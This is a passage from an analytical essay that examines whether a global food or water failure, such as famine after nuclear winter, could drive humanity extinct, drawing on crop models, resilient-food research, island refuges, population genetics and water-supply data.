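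The losses vary widely between countries. In the largest case, China and the United States lose about 99% of their food calories, while India loses about 65%. Australia does much better because it relies on wheat, and the cooler climate there reduces spring wheat yields only slightly or even raises them. New Zealand also does better than most countries, which is one reason researchers are interested in island refuges. The researchers add that many refugees would probably head for both countries, but the food calculation doesn't include them.

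### What has changed since 2022

No later study seems to have replaced these estimates. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses the range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food. Its skin cancer estimates illustrate how large such a famine could be. In one scenario, the war leads to about 17,000 fewer skin cancer deaths over a century, but only about 1,100 fewer once the calculation allows for the famine, because so many of the people who might have avoided the disease would already have starved.

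Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, tested the crop losses with a different model, looking only at maize and assuming that farmers would plant faster-maturing types as temperatures fell. Annual production still dropped by 7% in the smallest soot case and 80% in the largest, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. Damage from ultraviolet light peaked six to eight years after the war, well after the worst of the cold. The results broadly agree with the earlier ones, though the two teams shared some members.

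All such models are based on crops that grew in ordinary sunlight. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports on staple crops grown in chambers that reproduced the expected light and temperature. Wheat, canola and potatoes gave viable yields under the conditions expected in the tropics. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the crop models had not allowed for. One experiment can't establish how a whole field would behave, but it suggests that the models may overestimate temperate wheat yields. It also gives some experimental support to the finding that people near the equator could still grow food.

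The main dispute is about the soot. Jehn's review describes estimates ranging from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed, depending mostly on how well modern cities would burn. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, expect milder effects, but other scientists can't easily check their calculations because the data and code are hard to obtain. Critics of the more severe estimates reply that a small group produced most of them, using pessimistic assumptions. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

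For the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee convened at the request of the US Congress reviewed the evidence but did no modelling of its own. The committee suggests that future studies of a large war assume 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the 2022 famine model. It also thinks countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It found that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next, and that the fires and the human response are among the most uncertain parts.

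If the critics are right about soot, a nuclear war is less likely to destroy most of the world's harvest. But that has little bearing on what would happen if a harvest did fail on that scale. In the argument about AI, nuclear war stands in for any shock that destroys most of the world's crops, so how a failed harvest leads to famine matters more than how burning cities darken the sky.

Assumptions about trade and adaptation affect those later steps. Jehn cites 2024 work by Rivers and colleagues in which people could prevent many of the famine deaths, and possibly all of them, if trade continued and they adapted quickly and on a large scale, partly by producing resilient foods. Jehn wrote the review with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that develops such foods, so it may be biased towards optimism. But Jehn also says plainly that almost nobody has studied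 how countries would maintain trade after a nuclear war. Estimates of five billion deaths and of almost none depend on different conditions, and researchers don't know how likely either set of conditions is.

### Several harvests at once

Most bad harvests are regional. When drought ruins the wheat in one country, importers can usually buy from another or draw on stocks. This becomes much harder if several of the world's main grain regions, often called breadbaskets, fail together or if the failures continue for years.

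In an earlier study of the smallest soot case, based on six crop models, reserves and trade largely make up for the first year's losses. But the bad harvests continue, and the reserves run down. By the fifth year, the amount of maize and wheat available has fallen by 13% worldwide and by more than 20% in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion. Many of these countries import grain, so their supply can fall even without an especially bad harvest at home, because exporters have less to sell.

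Tzachor argues that such failures could become more likely and reinforce one another. In one of the essay's four pathways, a warmer climate reduces harvests, leading to unrest and migration that discourage the investment farmers need to adapt. Parts of this have happened before. The essay cites research linking the food crisis of 2007–2008 to unrest in 61 countries and violent riots in 23. However, Tzachor presents the pathways as hypotheses and gives no probabilities. Even in the "perfect storm" at the end of the essay, billions of people are malnourished but not all of them die.

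The food system faced much milder shocks in 2026. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world, damaged rice crops. Fighting disrupted exports through the Black Sea, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced production of nitrogen fertiliser. Even so, FAO (2026) described supplies as generally comfortable in November, though tighter for rice, sugar and vegetable oils. The food system can evidently absorb several moderate shocks in one year, but none of these came close to halving a harvest, and expensive fertiliser may reduce later harvests more than it reduced this one.

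### Without electricity and industry

Fields could also produce little food in good weather if industry stopped supplying the fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and fuel that large modern harvests depend on. Jehn reports a 2024 estimate by Moersdorf and colleagues that losing these inputs could reduce food production by up to 70%, with part of that loss adding to losses from the climate.

Losses from two causes can compound. If cold weather halves the harvest and a lack of fertiliser and pesticides removes 70% of what is left, 15% of the original harvest remains. If the cold removes 90%, as in the largest soot case, the same shortage leaves 3%, which is enough cereal for about 400 million people.

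That last figure is probably too low, because the 70% is the upper end of an estimate and partly overlaps with losses the climate would cause anyway. Where cold has killed a crop, for instance, a lack of fertiliser can't reduce the yield further. The loss would also be smaller on farms that use few industrial inputs today. Their yields are often low for that reason, but farmers who have never been able to afford fertiliser would not lose a harvest if the factories that make it closed.

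If fertiliser factories stopped, yields would fall over the following seasons as supplies ran out, more slowly than in a sudden freeze. Crops already in the ground would usually have had some fertiliser, and farmers might have more in store. Losing electricity, however, would disrupt the movement of food almost at once. Blouin and colleagues studied this problem in 2024, and in the review's summary, a catastrophic loss of electricity disrupts the food supply chain. People could therefore go hungry while there was still grain in the silos and crops in the fields.

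Large grain stocks are less reassuring if people can't mill, transport and ration the grain. The estimate of 21 to 22 months depends on their being able to, and Richards assumes that American infrastructure remains undamaged. Without power or fuel, a city might run out of food in weeks even though the country had enough for a year or more. People living near the silos would be much better off.

### When trade stops

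FAO forecasts that countries will trade about 508 million tonnes of cereals in 2026/27, or 17% of the world harvest. The countries that import this grain often can't replace it.

In the 2022 famine model, ending all food trade would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without a full ration even if harvests stayed at their 2010 level. The smallest soot case leaves fewer people short, 255 million, but it assumes that people would eat half of the feed grain as well as that trade would end. The calories available to people rise by about 13% in that case despite the colder weather, so most of the hunger seems to come from closed borders rather than the cold.

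Governments might well close their borders to food exports. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own people, which made the shortage worse for everyone else and gave other exporters a reason to do the same. Jehn thinks a similar cascade of trade bans is quite likely after a nuclear war. A government that keeps its grain at home may be acting sensibly from its own point of view, even if it causes a famine abroad.

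A ban on food exports changes who goes hungry, but the exporter's own people can still eat the grain it withholds, unless it rots. A complete breakdown of trade would therefore kill many people in countries that depend on imports while leaving some exporters with more food than before. If farmers everywhere lose access to fertiliser and fuel, however, total production falls, and even a country that exports food can end up growing less than it needs.

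Trade failure could spread a regional disaster to hundreds of millions of people far away, but it would not by itself bring famine to everyone, so it gives only limited support to the premise of reach.

### Fast enough, but not complete

If 90% of the harvest failed, the world's stocks would last about eight months even with perfect sharing. In the 2022 model, billions of people have no food by the end of the second year. People can adapt during that time by eating feed grain, planting hardier crops or building factories for resilient foods, but a response that took three years to organise would come too late for most of the people who needed it.

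A severe enough shock could damage the food supply of almost every country at once, as happens in the largest soot case. But some countries would lose much less than others, and production does not fall to zero in any of the global estimates described here. In the largest soot case, about a tenth of the world's crop calories remain at the lowest point, or about 3% with the pessimistic allowance for lost industry.

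Extinction would require a far larger loss than these. At 2,100 kcal each a day, 5,000 people, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, need about 1,100 tonnes of cereals a year, or roughly one part in 2.7 million of the present harvest. To starve humanity down to that number, a disaster would have to destroy more than 99.9999% of what farmers now grow, or keep people from reaching what was left, until every local store ran out.

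Richards considers a similar case, in which every crop dies instantly and none can grow again. Richards uses it as a deliberately extreme test, describes an instantaneous loss as unrealistic and doesn't tie it to any particular cause. Models of cold weather and lost fertiliser can't rule out a different cause that would do more damage, so someone who expects an AI to bring about total crop loss would have to say what that cause is and why it would affect every field.

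The models also miss local differences because they use national averages. A country where the average person is starving may still have a valley with a decent potato crop. The 2022 study estimates that most countries in the largest case would feed less than a quarter of their people, but it was not designed to show whether the last few thousand people in a particular place would have enough to eat.

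## How survivors would eat, and how many would be enough

The famine estimates assume that after a failed harvest people would eat much the same foods as before, in smaller amounts. But people could also ration what they had, feed themselves before their animals, and make food in ways less dependent on the weather. Most of the research on these options comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Its co-founder David Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce started the field in 2014 with a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a 2025 review by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, updates that work. It defines a resilient food as one that can feed a large share of the world, that producers can keep making during the catastrophe, and that can reach people before stored food runs out. The third condition is hard to meet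 because the world's food stores would last only about half a year.

The most complete attempt to add the options together is *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues. It takes the largest soot case from the 2022 famine model and calculates, for each month over ten years, what share of people could have 2,100 kcal a day. Its headline figures are for the worst month. Like the famine model, it assumes that everyone without a full ration gets nothing.

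### Eating what already exists

Some measures need almost no new equipment. Rivers and colleagues assume that food prices would triple and that waste would fall from 24–29% of production to 6–10%. Governments could also ration stored grain and meat, which in this model mostly changes when the stored food is eaten. Harvests are worst in the third and fourth years, so a country that uses up its stores in the first year has none left to supplement those harvests.

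Diverting feed and fuel crops to people would provide much more food. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and fuel and other uses take another 9%. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that using all these crops as human food could feed about four billion more people. The gain is large because a chicken needs about eight calories of feed for every calorie of food it yields, and cattle need more than thirty.

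A smaller harvest leaves less animal feed to divert to people, but diverting it can still decide whether a country starves. In a normal year, Argentina grows enough calories for about 600 million people, and has enough left for about 110 million after feeding its animals and making biofuel. In the largest soot case, it could not feed its own population if its livestock and biofuel industries continued unchanged. If it stopped giving crops to those industries, it could feed almost four times its population.

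The timing is less certain. In the simpler version of the model, fuel makers stop using food crops after six months and farmers stop feeding edible crops to animals after twelve. In the more optimistic version, food goes to people first in any month when they would otherwise go short. Rivers and colleagues concede that this could fail unless governments prepared laws in advance, because switching so quickly may not be profitable. Existing laws could even hinder the switch. Fuel makers in the United States and many other countries must produce a fixed volume of biofuel whatever the harvest, so in a bad year the whole shortage could fall on food and feed.

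Slaughtering livestock provides meat only once, and people would have to dry, salt or can it for it to last until the coldest years. Slaughterhouses can't easily speed up, so García Martínez and colleagues think it would be easier to stop breeding animals and keep slaughtering them at the usual rate. Farmers could keep some cattle, sheep and goats alive on grass and straw, which people can't digest. If dairy cows could live on this diet, their milk might supply about 8.5% of the calories the world needs. But Holsteins, the main dairy breed in much of the world, usually eat a lot of grain, and it is unclear how they would do on wheat straw for years.

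### Foods that people would have to build up

Seaweed is the quickest of the new foods to start. Rivers and colleagues allow one month before construction begins. A farm needs little more than ropes, buoys, anchors and boats, and seaweed tolerates cold and dim light. García Martínez and colleagues cite a study in which production reached the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs in less than a year. People couldn't eat that much, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. The 2024 model therefore limits seaweed to 10% of calories.

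Even 10% would require builders to add 2,100 square kilometres of farm a day, using about 70,000 tonnes of rope, roughly 300 times the daily output of synthetic rope in 2016. Rivers and colleagues answer that the world already makes enough of the plastic and would need to turn more of it into rope. They also point to the South China Sea, where seaweed farms grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 square kilometres) in 2011. The plan calls for about 140 times that growth every day. Workers would then have to dry the seaweed in cold, damp weather, and drying already accounts for about half the cost.

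Paper mills could start switching to making sugar after about two months. They already separate wood into its parts, including cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. A further step would split the chain into digestible sugars. In the model, two-thirds of the world's paper mills make this change. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that a day's calories would cost $0.43 to $0.91 per person. They also calculate that all the logs and crop residues the world produces could yield enough sugar to meet everyone's calorie needs, though nobody expects to collect them all. Sugar contains no protein, fat or vitamins, so people would need other foods too.

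Greenhouses also have a two-month delay in the model. Simple ones of wood and plastic sheeting trap enough heat to help crops that would otherwise fail. The model includes 190 million hectares of them, while farmers had about 1.3 million hectares worldwide in 2019. García Martínez and colleagues say greenhouses might provide about 30% of the world's food after the first year, but nobody has tested building them nearly this fast.

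New rotations of hardy crops would take about ten months to affect the harvest, two before farmers planted them and eight after. Potatoes, sugar beet, rapeseed and wheat would move from cool countries towards the tropics, where the ground would be less likely to freeze. Farmers in the cool countries might have no harvest.

Rivers and colleagues use a simple rule to estimate how much relocating crops would raise harvests. If the cold leaves a country with a fraction *f* of its normal harvest, relocation raises this to *f* to the power of 0.8. In the coldest year, an average harvest of 11% of normal becomes 17%, though a country with no harvest would still have none. The modellers chose the exponent to produce that average improvement, so the rule applies one estimate to many countries and does not test it. Farmers would also need seed, which someone would have to hold back while people were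 hungry, and they would need to learn to grow unfamiliar crops.

Protein from microbes would take the longest to produce in large amounts. Some bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Producers grow them in tanks and dry them into a powder called single cell protein. In models by García Martínez and colleagues, this powder could meet the world's protein needs within a few years, at $0.15 to $0.25 per person per day. In the 2024 model, companies start building factories within two months but stop after 33 months, because a factory that opened later would have too few years to earn back its cost.

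Fermentation and chemical synthesis can also produce fats, carbohydrates, protein, amino acids and vitamins without farms, according to *Food Without Agriculture* (García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger, 2024). ALLFED expects synthetic fats and protein from hydrogen-eating bacteria to compete on price with foods such as butter and egg powder, which cost about $4 to $7 per dry kilogram, but does not expect synthetic carbohydrates to be competitive.

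### Adding the responses together

With no adaptation and no food trade, 15% of people, or about 1.2 billion, would have enough to eat in the worst month. Each row of the table adds measures to those in the row above.

| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, with fuel and feed crops diverted within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, with people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
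| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The new foods save many lives even without trade between countries, but only 68% of humanity would get a ration. Feeding the rest requires trade, because in the model one country's surplus can't otherwise make up for another's shortage.

Rationing and new foods also work better together. In closed countries, the new foods add 11 percentage points without rationing and 17 if people have saved their stores, probably because stored food has to last until the new food arrives. Nigeria, for example, has a late growing season and small reserves, so in the model its people run short in the first six months, before most of the new production can help them.

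The 109% figure is for a world that has prepared and keeps functioning. Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case and say their percentages are probably upper bounds on survival, especially without trade. They leave out war damage, riots, migration, hoarding and economic collapse. Even in their runs without food trade, they assume that food moves freely within each country and that farmers can buy fertiliser and seed from abroad. They also count any diet with enough calories as adequate.

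Food trade would probably shrink even before any government banned exports. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models food trade between countries. In the model, a severe loss of sunlight cut imports by 50% to 100% in many countries because it ruined the harvests of important exporters. A loss of infrastructure of the same overall size affected countries more evenly, and most lost 25% to 50% of their imports.

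Without electricity and industry, several of the new foods would disappear. Paper mills and gas-fed tanks need power, chemicals and spare parts, and the greenhouse plan needs factories that make plastic sheet. García Martínez and colleagues accept this, and expect that people would rely on diverted crops and simple foods if a catastrophe destroyed infrastructure as well as blocking sunlight. They leave open whether some shocks would break down social order however well people had prepared.

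García Martínez and colleagues say that nearly everything they describe still needs trials, from drying seaweed at scale to turning paper mills into sugar plants. Some leaf protein might be toxic, and García Martínez says in Advanced Science News' *How carbon dioxide and biomass could become resilient, sustainable food sources* that the health effects of industrial foods need more research.

ALLFED's researchers reply that they aim to find out whether enough food is possible in principle. They estimate that research and pilot plants would cost between $30 million and $300 million. They also think preparation could make trade more likely, since a country that knows it can make more food has less reason to keep all of it. Governments can reorganise a food supply quickly. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched to staple crops, and rationing improved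 the diets of Britain's poorest people. However, Britain was still importing food, and its fields still had sunlight.

ALLFED paid for the 2024 study and employs most of the people who wrote it, which is another reason for caution about the highest figure. But the lowest figure matters more for human extinction. Even with closed borders and no adaptation, in the model more than a billion people would still have enough food through the worst month.

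The industrial foods matter in the case Richards considered, the total loss of crops. A disease that killed every crop might leave seaweed, fish, trees and natural gas untouched. García Martínez and colleagues report seaweed yields of 900 to 3,300 dry tonnes per square kilometre a year. Five thousand people need about 1,100 tonnes of cereals a year, so one or two square kilometres could produce a similar weight of seaweed. Growing that much would take far less than 70,000 tonnes of rope a day, though nobody could live on seaweed alone.

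### Islands in a nuclear winter

A few countries might survive without any of the new foods. The sea keeps islands warmer than the interiors of continents, and many southern islands are far from likely targets. Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, looked for island nations whose societies could survive.

Boyd and Wilson first checked whether each island could still produce enough food for its own people in a severe nuclear winter (a threshold analysis). They then rated the islands on published measures of features that help a society withstand shocks. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. The list includes both rich food exporters and small countries where many people still grow their own food. Iceland is close to the Arctic Circle, but it catches a great deal of fish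 for a population of about 400,000, which probably explains its place.

García Martínez and colleagues say that New Zealand, the case study, might be able to feed its whole population in the largest soot case without using any of the crops it feeds to animals. They cite a second study, which found that the country's present harvest of frost-resistant crops would be too small to feed it, but that farmers could grow enough by planting more. The two findings are compatible because New Zealand produces large amounts of milk and meat from grass and exports most of it.

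New Zealand's weakness is in getting food from the farm to the plate. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all of its petrol and diesel. Once the fuel ran out, tractors and milk tankers would stop. Pumps, power lines and milking machines would keep working until they needed parts that nobody in the country makes. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures in energy and manufacturing could lead to rapid social breakdown, even though the country would have enough food. Farmers could partly make up for the lost fuel by growing rapeseed and turning its oil into diesel. Wheat would then be a good crop to plant, because it yields a lot of food for the fuel used to grow it.

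A little planning could help a great deal. *New Zealand island nations could produce enough food in nuclear winter* (2023), a University of Otago press release, reports, however, that the researchers knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe and no decision about who would get rations first.

Boyd and Wilson looked for islands that might preserve a complex technological society and help to rebuild others, which is a much higher standard than bare survival. An island could fail that test and still have survivors. If New Zealand's economy collapsed and 99% of its 5.3 million people died, the remaining 53,000 would be more than ten times the tournament's threshold for extinction, and some of them would have sheep, potatoes and fishing boats.

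In *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, Wilson, Valler and colleagues looked at what happened on 31 large, populated islands after the largest eruption in recorded history. But Tambora cooled the world by less than one degree on average, so how those islands fared is weak evidence of how islands would fare in a nuclear winter with more than ten times as much cooling.

*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* mentions a general objection to refuges, which is that they would seldom matter because most catastrophes would either leave survivors in plenty of other places or kill the people in the refuge too. This is a good reason not to spend too much on bunkers. But it supports the case for extinction only if the food shock is very large, because humanity survives the smaller disasters with or without a refuge.

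### The smallest group that could carry on

Estimates of the minimum viable population for human survivors range from a few hundred people to several thousand. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that as few as 300 survivors might be able to restore the population. Conservation biologists have often used a rule of thumb of 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over a long period. Estimates for wild animals are often in the thousands.

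The numbers differ partly because they answer different questions. A small group loses genetic variety by chance, since some versions of a gene happen not to pass to the next generation. In the standard model, the share of the original variety left after *t* generations is

(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*,

where *N* is the effective population, roughly the number of adults who contribute equally to the next generation. This is smaller than the number of people, because it leaves out children and older adults and because some couples have more children than others. A community of 300 might have an effective population of about 100.

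| Effective population | Variety left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Ten generations is about 250 years. A group needs far fewer people to get through that period than to remain healthy for 2,500 years. The table also assumes that the group never grows. Three hundred people growing by 2% a year would double about every 35 years and reach 4,800 in 140 years, after which they would lose genetic variety very slowly.

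Bad luck could also wipe out a small population. A group of 300 could have too few girls in one generation, lose most of its adults in a storm at sea, or catch a disease that a larger population would survive. Researchers arrive at larger numbers if they include such accidents or require a 99% chance of survival rather than 90%. Estimates from wild animals may also fit people poorly, because people can store food, arrange marriages to avoid inbreeding and move when a place becomes dangerous. But wild animals already feed themselves, while most people alive today have never had to live on food they grew and would need to learn how.

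So 300 survivors could be enough under good conditions. Several groups would have much better prospects than one, particularly if they could eventually meet.

### Would collapse lead to extinction?

In a 2020 essay funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely the collapse of civilisation would be to lead fairly directly to extinction. She assumes that a catastrophe has already happened, and does not estimate the chance of the catastrophe itself or the chance that the survivors would ever rebuild modern technology. She calls the essay a first step.

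The essay covers three cases. In the first, half of humanity dies and most buildings and roads survive. In the second, 90% die, and the survivors face damaged infrastructure and a colder climate. In the third, 99.99% die, which leaves about 800,000 people. Rodriguez considers extinction unlikely in every case, but is less confident as the cases get worse.

Much of the argument depends on what Rodriguez calls a grace period. When a large share of humanity dies, the survivors inherit food, tools, clothes and fuel meant for many more people. They may fight over these supplies, and many more may die, but what remains could keep a smaller group alive for a year or longer. During that time they can learn to farm, fish and hunt. The period lasts longest when the catastrophe kills people quickly and leaves their food behind, as a pandemic would.

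Rodriguez's argument is weaker for a famine than for a plague that kills the same number. People in a famine die because the food has gone, so the survivors do not inherit full warehouses. They still have land, tools and houses, and those who already live by farming or fishing may not need a grace period at all.

80,000 Hours describes two extinction scenarios that Rodriguez rejects. In the first, a nuclear winter makes farming impossible across much of the world for about ten years, and the survivors fail to find other food. Rodriguez replies that the effects would vary from place to place. Survivors would live in many separate groups, and while some starved, others, in New Zealand for example, could fish, gather seaweed and grow potatoes. In the second scenario, people fight over supplies for so long that nobody restarts farming. Rodriguez replies that some groups might destroy themselves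 this way, but it would be very strange if they all did.

Both replies rely on the idea that if many separate groups survive, some may last even if most fail. Suppose that 100 groups survive and each has only a 5% chance of lasting. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if one cause decides the fate of every group, that chance stays near 95%. Separate groups therefore protect the species only against dangers that can strike some groups without striking the rest, such as a local drought or a quarrel over the village stores. A worldwide winter is a partly shared danger, although it would be milder near the equator or the sea. The argument works well against starvation after a temporary shock, but less well against damage that gets worse everywhere for centuries.

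### What the human past can show

The human population has been small before. Living people have low genetic variety for such a large and widespread species, and geneticists have often estimated the long-term effective population of our ancestors at about 10,000. Some have inferred a much tighter bottleneck about 900,000 years ago, with roughly 1,300 breeding adults for more than 100,000 years. Others think the method used can show a fall in total numbers when only the mixing between separate groups changed.

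The best-known claim is that only a few thousand people survived the eruption of Toba, a volcano in what is now Indonesia, which darkened the sky and cooled the climate about 74,000 years ago. The claim seemed to fit both the size of the eruption and the low genetic variety of people today. But ÓhÉigeartaigh says that more recent evidence makes a near-extinction unlikely, and cites a 2018 study by Yost of plant remains and charcoal in the sediment of Lake Malawi in East Africa. The study found little sign of the severe change in vegetation that a long volcanic winter should have caused. Migration could also explain the low genetic variety, because small groups left Africa and their descendants moved on in small groups again, each carrying only part of the variety of the group it had left.

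Whether or not the Toba eruption nearly killed everyone, it does not make a food shock look especially likely to cause extinction. If it did, a few thousand people with stone tools survived an enormous loss of food and eventually repopulated the world, though this would show that a food shock can come close to causing extinction. If it did not, people coped with one of the largest eruptions of the last few million years better than researchers once thought.

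The diseases that colonists brought from Europe to the Americas caused a more recent and better documented disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the Indigenous people there. Many societies collapsed and some peoples disappeared, but millions of descendants are alive today. The two continents had very different climates and ways of life, which gave some communities a chance to avoid the worst losses.

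The long record of human survival gives a rough limit on natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and others used the length of time that humans and their close relatives have existed to estimate that natural causes have a chance of less than one in 870,000 of ending humanity in any year. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Baum's warning that the estimate leaves out how old dangers might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter would now affect eight billion people who depend on trade, rather than scattered bands of hunters. That makes mass death much more likely than in the past, but it doesn't clearly make extinction more likely, because there are now far more people, living in more places. The record is also of little use for judging the danger from machines or engineered organisms, which no earlier human faced.

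### When nobody is left to eat the next harvest

A food shock that spares any self-sufficient region will not cause extinction unless something else kills the people there. The region can lose its electricity, its government and even most of its population, as long as a few hundred people, and preferably a few thousand, can grow or catch enough to eat year after year and raise children.

Someone who expects extinction through the loss of food has to explain why every such region would fail. The remaining sources of food fail for different reasons. A disease of cereals would not kill fish. Dim sunlight would damage crops and plankton but not methane-eating bacteria. A failed power grid would shut down the tanks where those bacteria grow, but would have little effect on a farmer who digs potatoes by hand. A single cause that ended all of these food sources would have to be very broad, and would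 probably damage much more than food.

Hunger might leave no survivors if an agent also pursued the people who remained, but they would then be dying from its pursuit as well as from hunger. Lasting damage could also leave no survivors, since even a well-stocked refuge would eventually run out of food. A community that can feed itself indefinitely still needs drinkable water and breathable air, and the argument that everyone would die would be much stronger if either could fail everywhere.

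## Whether water and air could be made to fail everywhere

People can survive for only about three days without water and a few minutes without oxygen. If either failed everywhere, nobody would have time to adapt, so the main doubt is whether a failure could reach everyone. People get water from many separate supplies, and one can fail while the others continue. Everyone shares a single atmosphere, so there would be no refuge if it failed, but it holds so much oxygen that using it up is very hard.

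### What people drink and what the world has

An adult needs roughly three litres of water a day. For 8.2 billion people, this comes to

8.2 billion people × 3 litres × 365 days ≈ 9 trillion litres a year,

or about 9 cubic kilometres (km³). In its latest World Water Development Report, the United Nations (2026) puts the world's renewable fresh water at about 43,000 km³ a year. This is the yearly flow of rivers plus the water that refills the ground. People withdraw about 4,000 km³ of it and drink about one part in 4,800.

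FAO's *AQUASTAT water data snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025) gives similar figures. It reports withdrawals of 3,855 km³ in 2022 and 5,326 cubic metres of renewable water per person, which implies a renewable total of about 42,600 km³. Only 63 of the 153 countries that FAO asked for data replied, so some national figures are estimates. But even if the true renewable total were half as large, it would still be thousands of times what people drink.

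| Use or supply | km³ a year |
|---|---|
| Drinking water for everyone | 9 |
| Output of desalination plants | about 23 |
| Withdrawals for homes and services | about 510 |
| Withdrawals for industry | about 590 |
| Withdrawals for farming | about 2,750 |
| All renewable fresh water | about 43,000 |

Desalination plants, which make fresh water from salt water, already produce about two and a half times as much water as humanity drinks. They need a lot of energy and serve only some places, so they could not supply everyone, but some people could go on drinking even if it stopped raining.

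Dry countries also have more water than their people drink. A person drinks about 1.1 cubic metres a year. Northern Africa, the driest region in the FAO data, has 565 cubic metres of renewable water per person. Kuwait has the least of any country, at 4.36 cubic metres, about four times what its people need to drink. Shortages are therefore mostly of clean water where people live, or of water for crops.

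### Rain and separate rivers

The sun evaporates water from the sea, and some of it falls on land as rain and snow. This supply would end everywhere only if most of that evaporation stopped. Less sunlight would mean less rain. But if 99% of the world's renewable water disappeared, the remaining 430 km³ a year would still be nearly 50 times what people drink. Much of it would be far from the people who needed it, and farming would already have failed in most places.

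Natural droughts have never come close to making water fail everywhere. Northeastern University's *How Regional Climate Patterns Prevent Large Scale Global Droughts* describes a study of synchronised droughts, in which distant regions dry out together, from 1901 to 2020. The largest area affected varied between 1.84% and 6.5% of the world's land, well below the sixth that others had claimed was possible. Ocean temperatures shift rainfall in ways that keep droughts from happening at the same time, although a warming climate works against this. Carrier Management (2026) reports related research from the University of Texas on how conditions in the Pacific affect water on land around the world. Scanlon, one of the researchers, says the problem is more about managing extremes, with too much water at some times and too little at others, than about the world running out of water.

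Both findings are about weather, so they can't rule out damage from other causes, such as pollution. But pollution in a river flows downstream to the sea without crossing into the next basin, and rain replaces the water in most rivers within weeks. A pollutant would therefore have to enter each river separately and keep entering it.

Pollution that fell with the rain could reach many river basins at once. Groundwater, which about two billion people mainly depend on, can stay polluted for decades because it moves so slowly. But the same slowness protects deep groundwater from pollution at the surface, often for years, so surface water and deep groundwater would be unlikely to fail together.

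New Zealand, which might be able to feed itself through a nuclear winter, has about 63,700 cubic metres of renewable water per person a year. Its total of about 330 km³ is more than 35 times what all of humanity drinks in a year. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, two of the other promising refuges, have about 57,000 and 32,000 cubic metres per person. The premise of reach therefore looks very weak for drinking water. To leave everyone without anything to drink, a disaster that ruined most of the world's supplies would also have to ruin thousands of others, including mountain streams and household rain tanks.

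### When the taps stop

City water supplies are much more fragile because they need electricity to pump water from a river or well, treat it, and push it through the pipes. Cities often store only a day or two's worth of treated water.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to millions of homes and many waterworks, and pipes froze and burst. State regulators counted more than 14 million people with disrupted water supplies, about half the state's population. Many had to boil their tap water, and some had none. The storm killed more than 200 people, but most died of cold, not thirst. In August 2022, the main treatment works in Jackson, Mississippi, failed after heavy rain and years of neglect. About 150,000 people lost reliable running water, and the authorities handed out bottled water until water pressure returned.

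In both cases help came from places that still had power. If the electricity failed across a whole continent, nobody could truck in enough water for every city. People would leave, or drink from rivers and ponds polluted by their own city's sewage, and a great many could die within weeks.

People who lose a safe water supply may still have water to drink. The United Nations reports that 2.1 billion people already lack safely managed drinking water. Some of them have clean water but must walk to fetch it, and others drink water that makes them ill. Dirty water kills more than a million people a year, many of them small children, yet the populations that depend on it survive and in many places are growing. A family that carries water from a spring would keep its supply if the power grid failed. The simultaneous failure of urban water systems could be a global catastrophe, but it would do the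 least harm to people who don't rely on those systems, and they are already the best placed to survive a catastrophe.

### Water for crops

Farmers withdraw more than 900 litres of irrigation water a day for every person alive, about 300 times what that person drinks. A region can therefore have plenty of drinking water and still be unable to grow its food.

Dependence on irrigation varies widely. Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno report that 23% of the world's cultivated land has irrigation equipment. The share is 46% in southern Asia but only 3.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, and 35 countries irrigate less than 1% of their cultivated land. Irrigated fields yield more than others, and a common estimate is that they produce about 40% of the world's food.

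If all irrigation stopped, these fields produced nothing, and cereal production fell by the same 40%, even perfect sharing of the remaining food would barely feed everyone. Famine could be severe in countries such as Egypt, where more than 90% of cultivated land has irrigation equipment. However, many irrigated fields get enough rain to grow something without irrigation.

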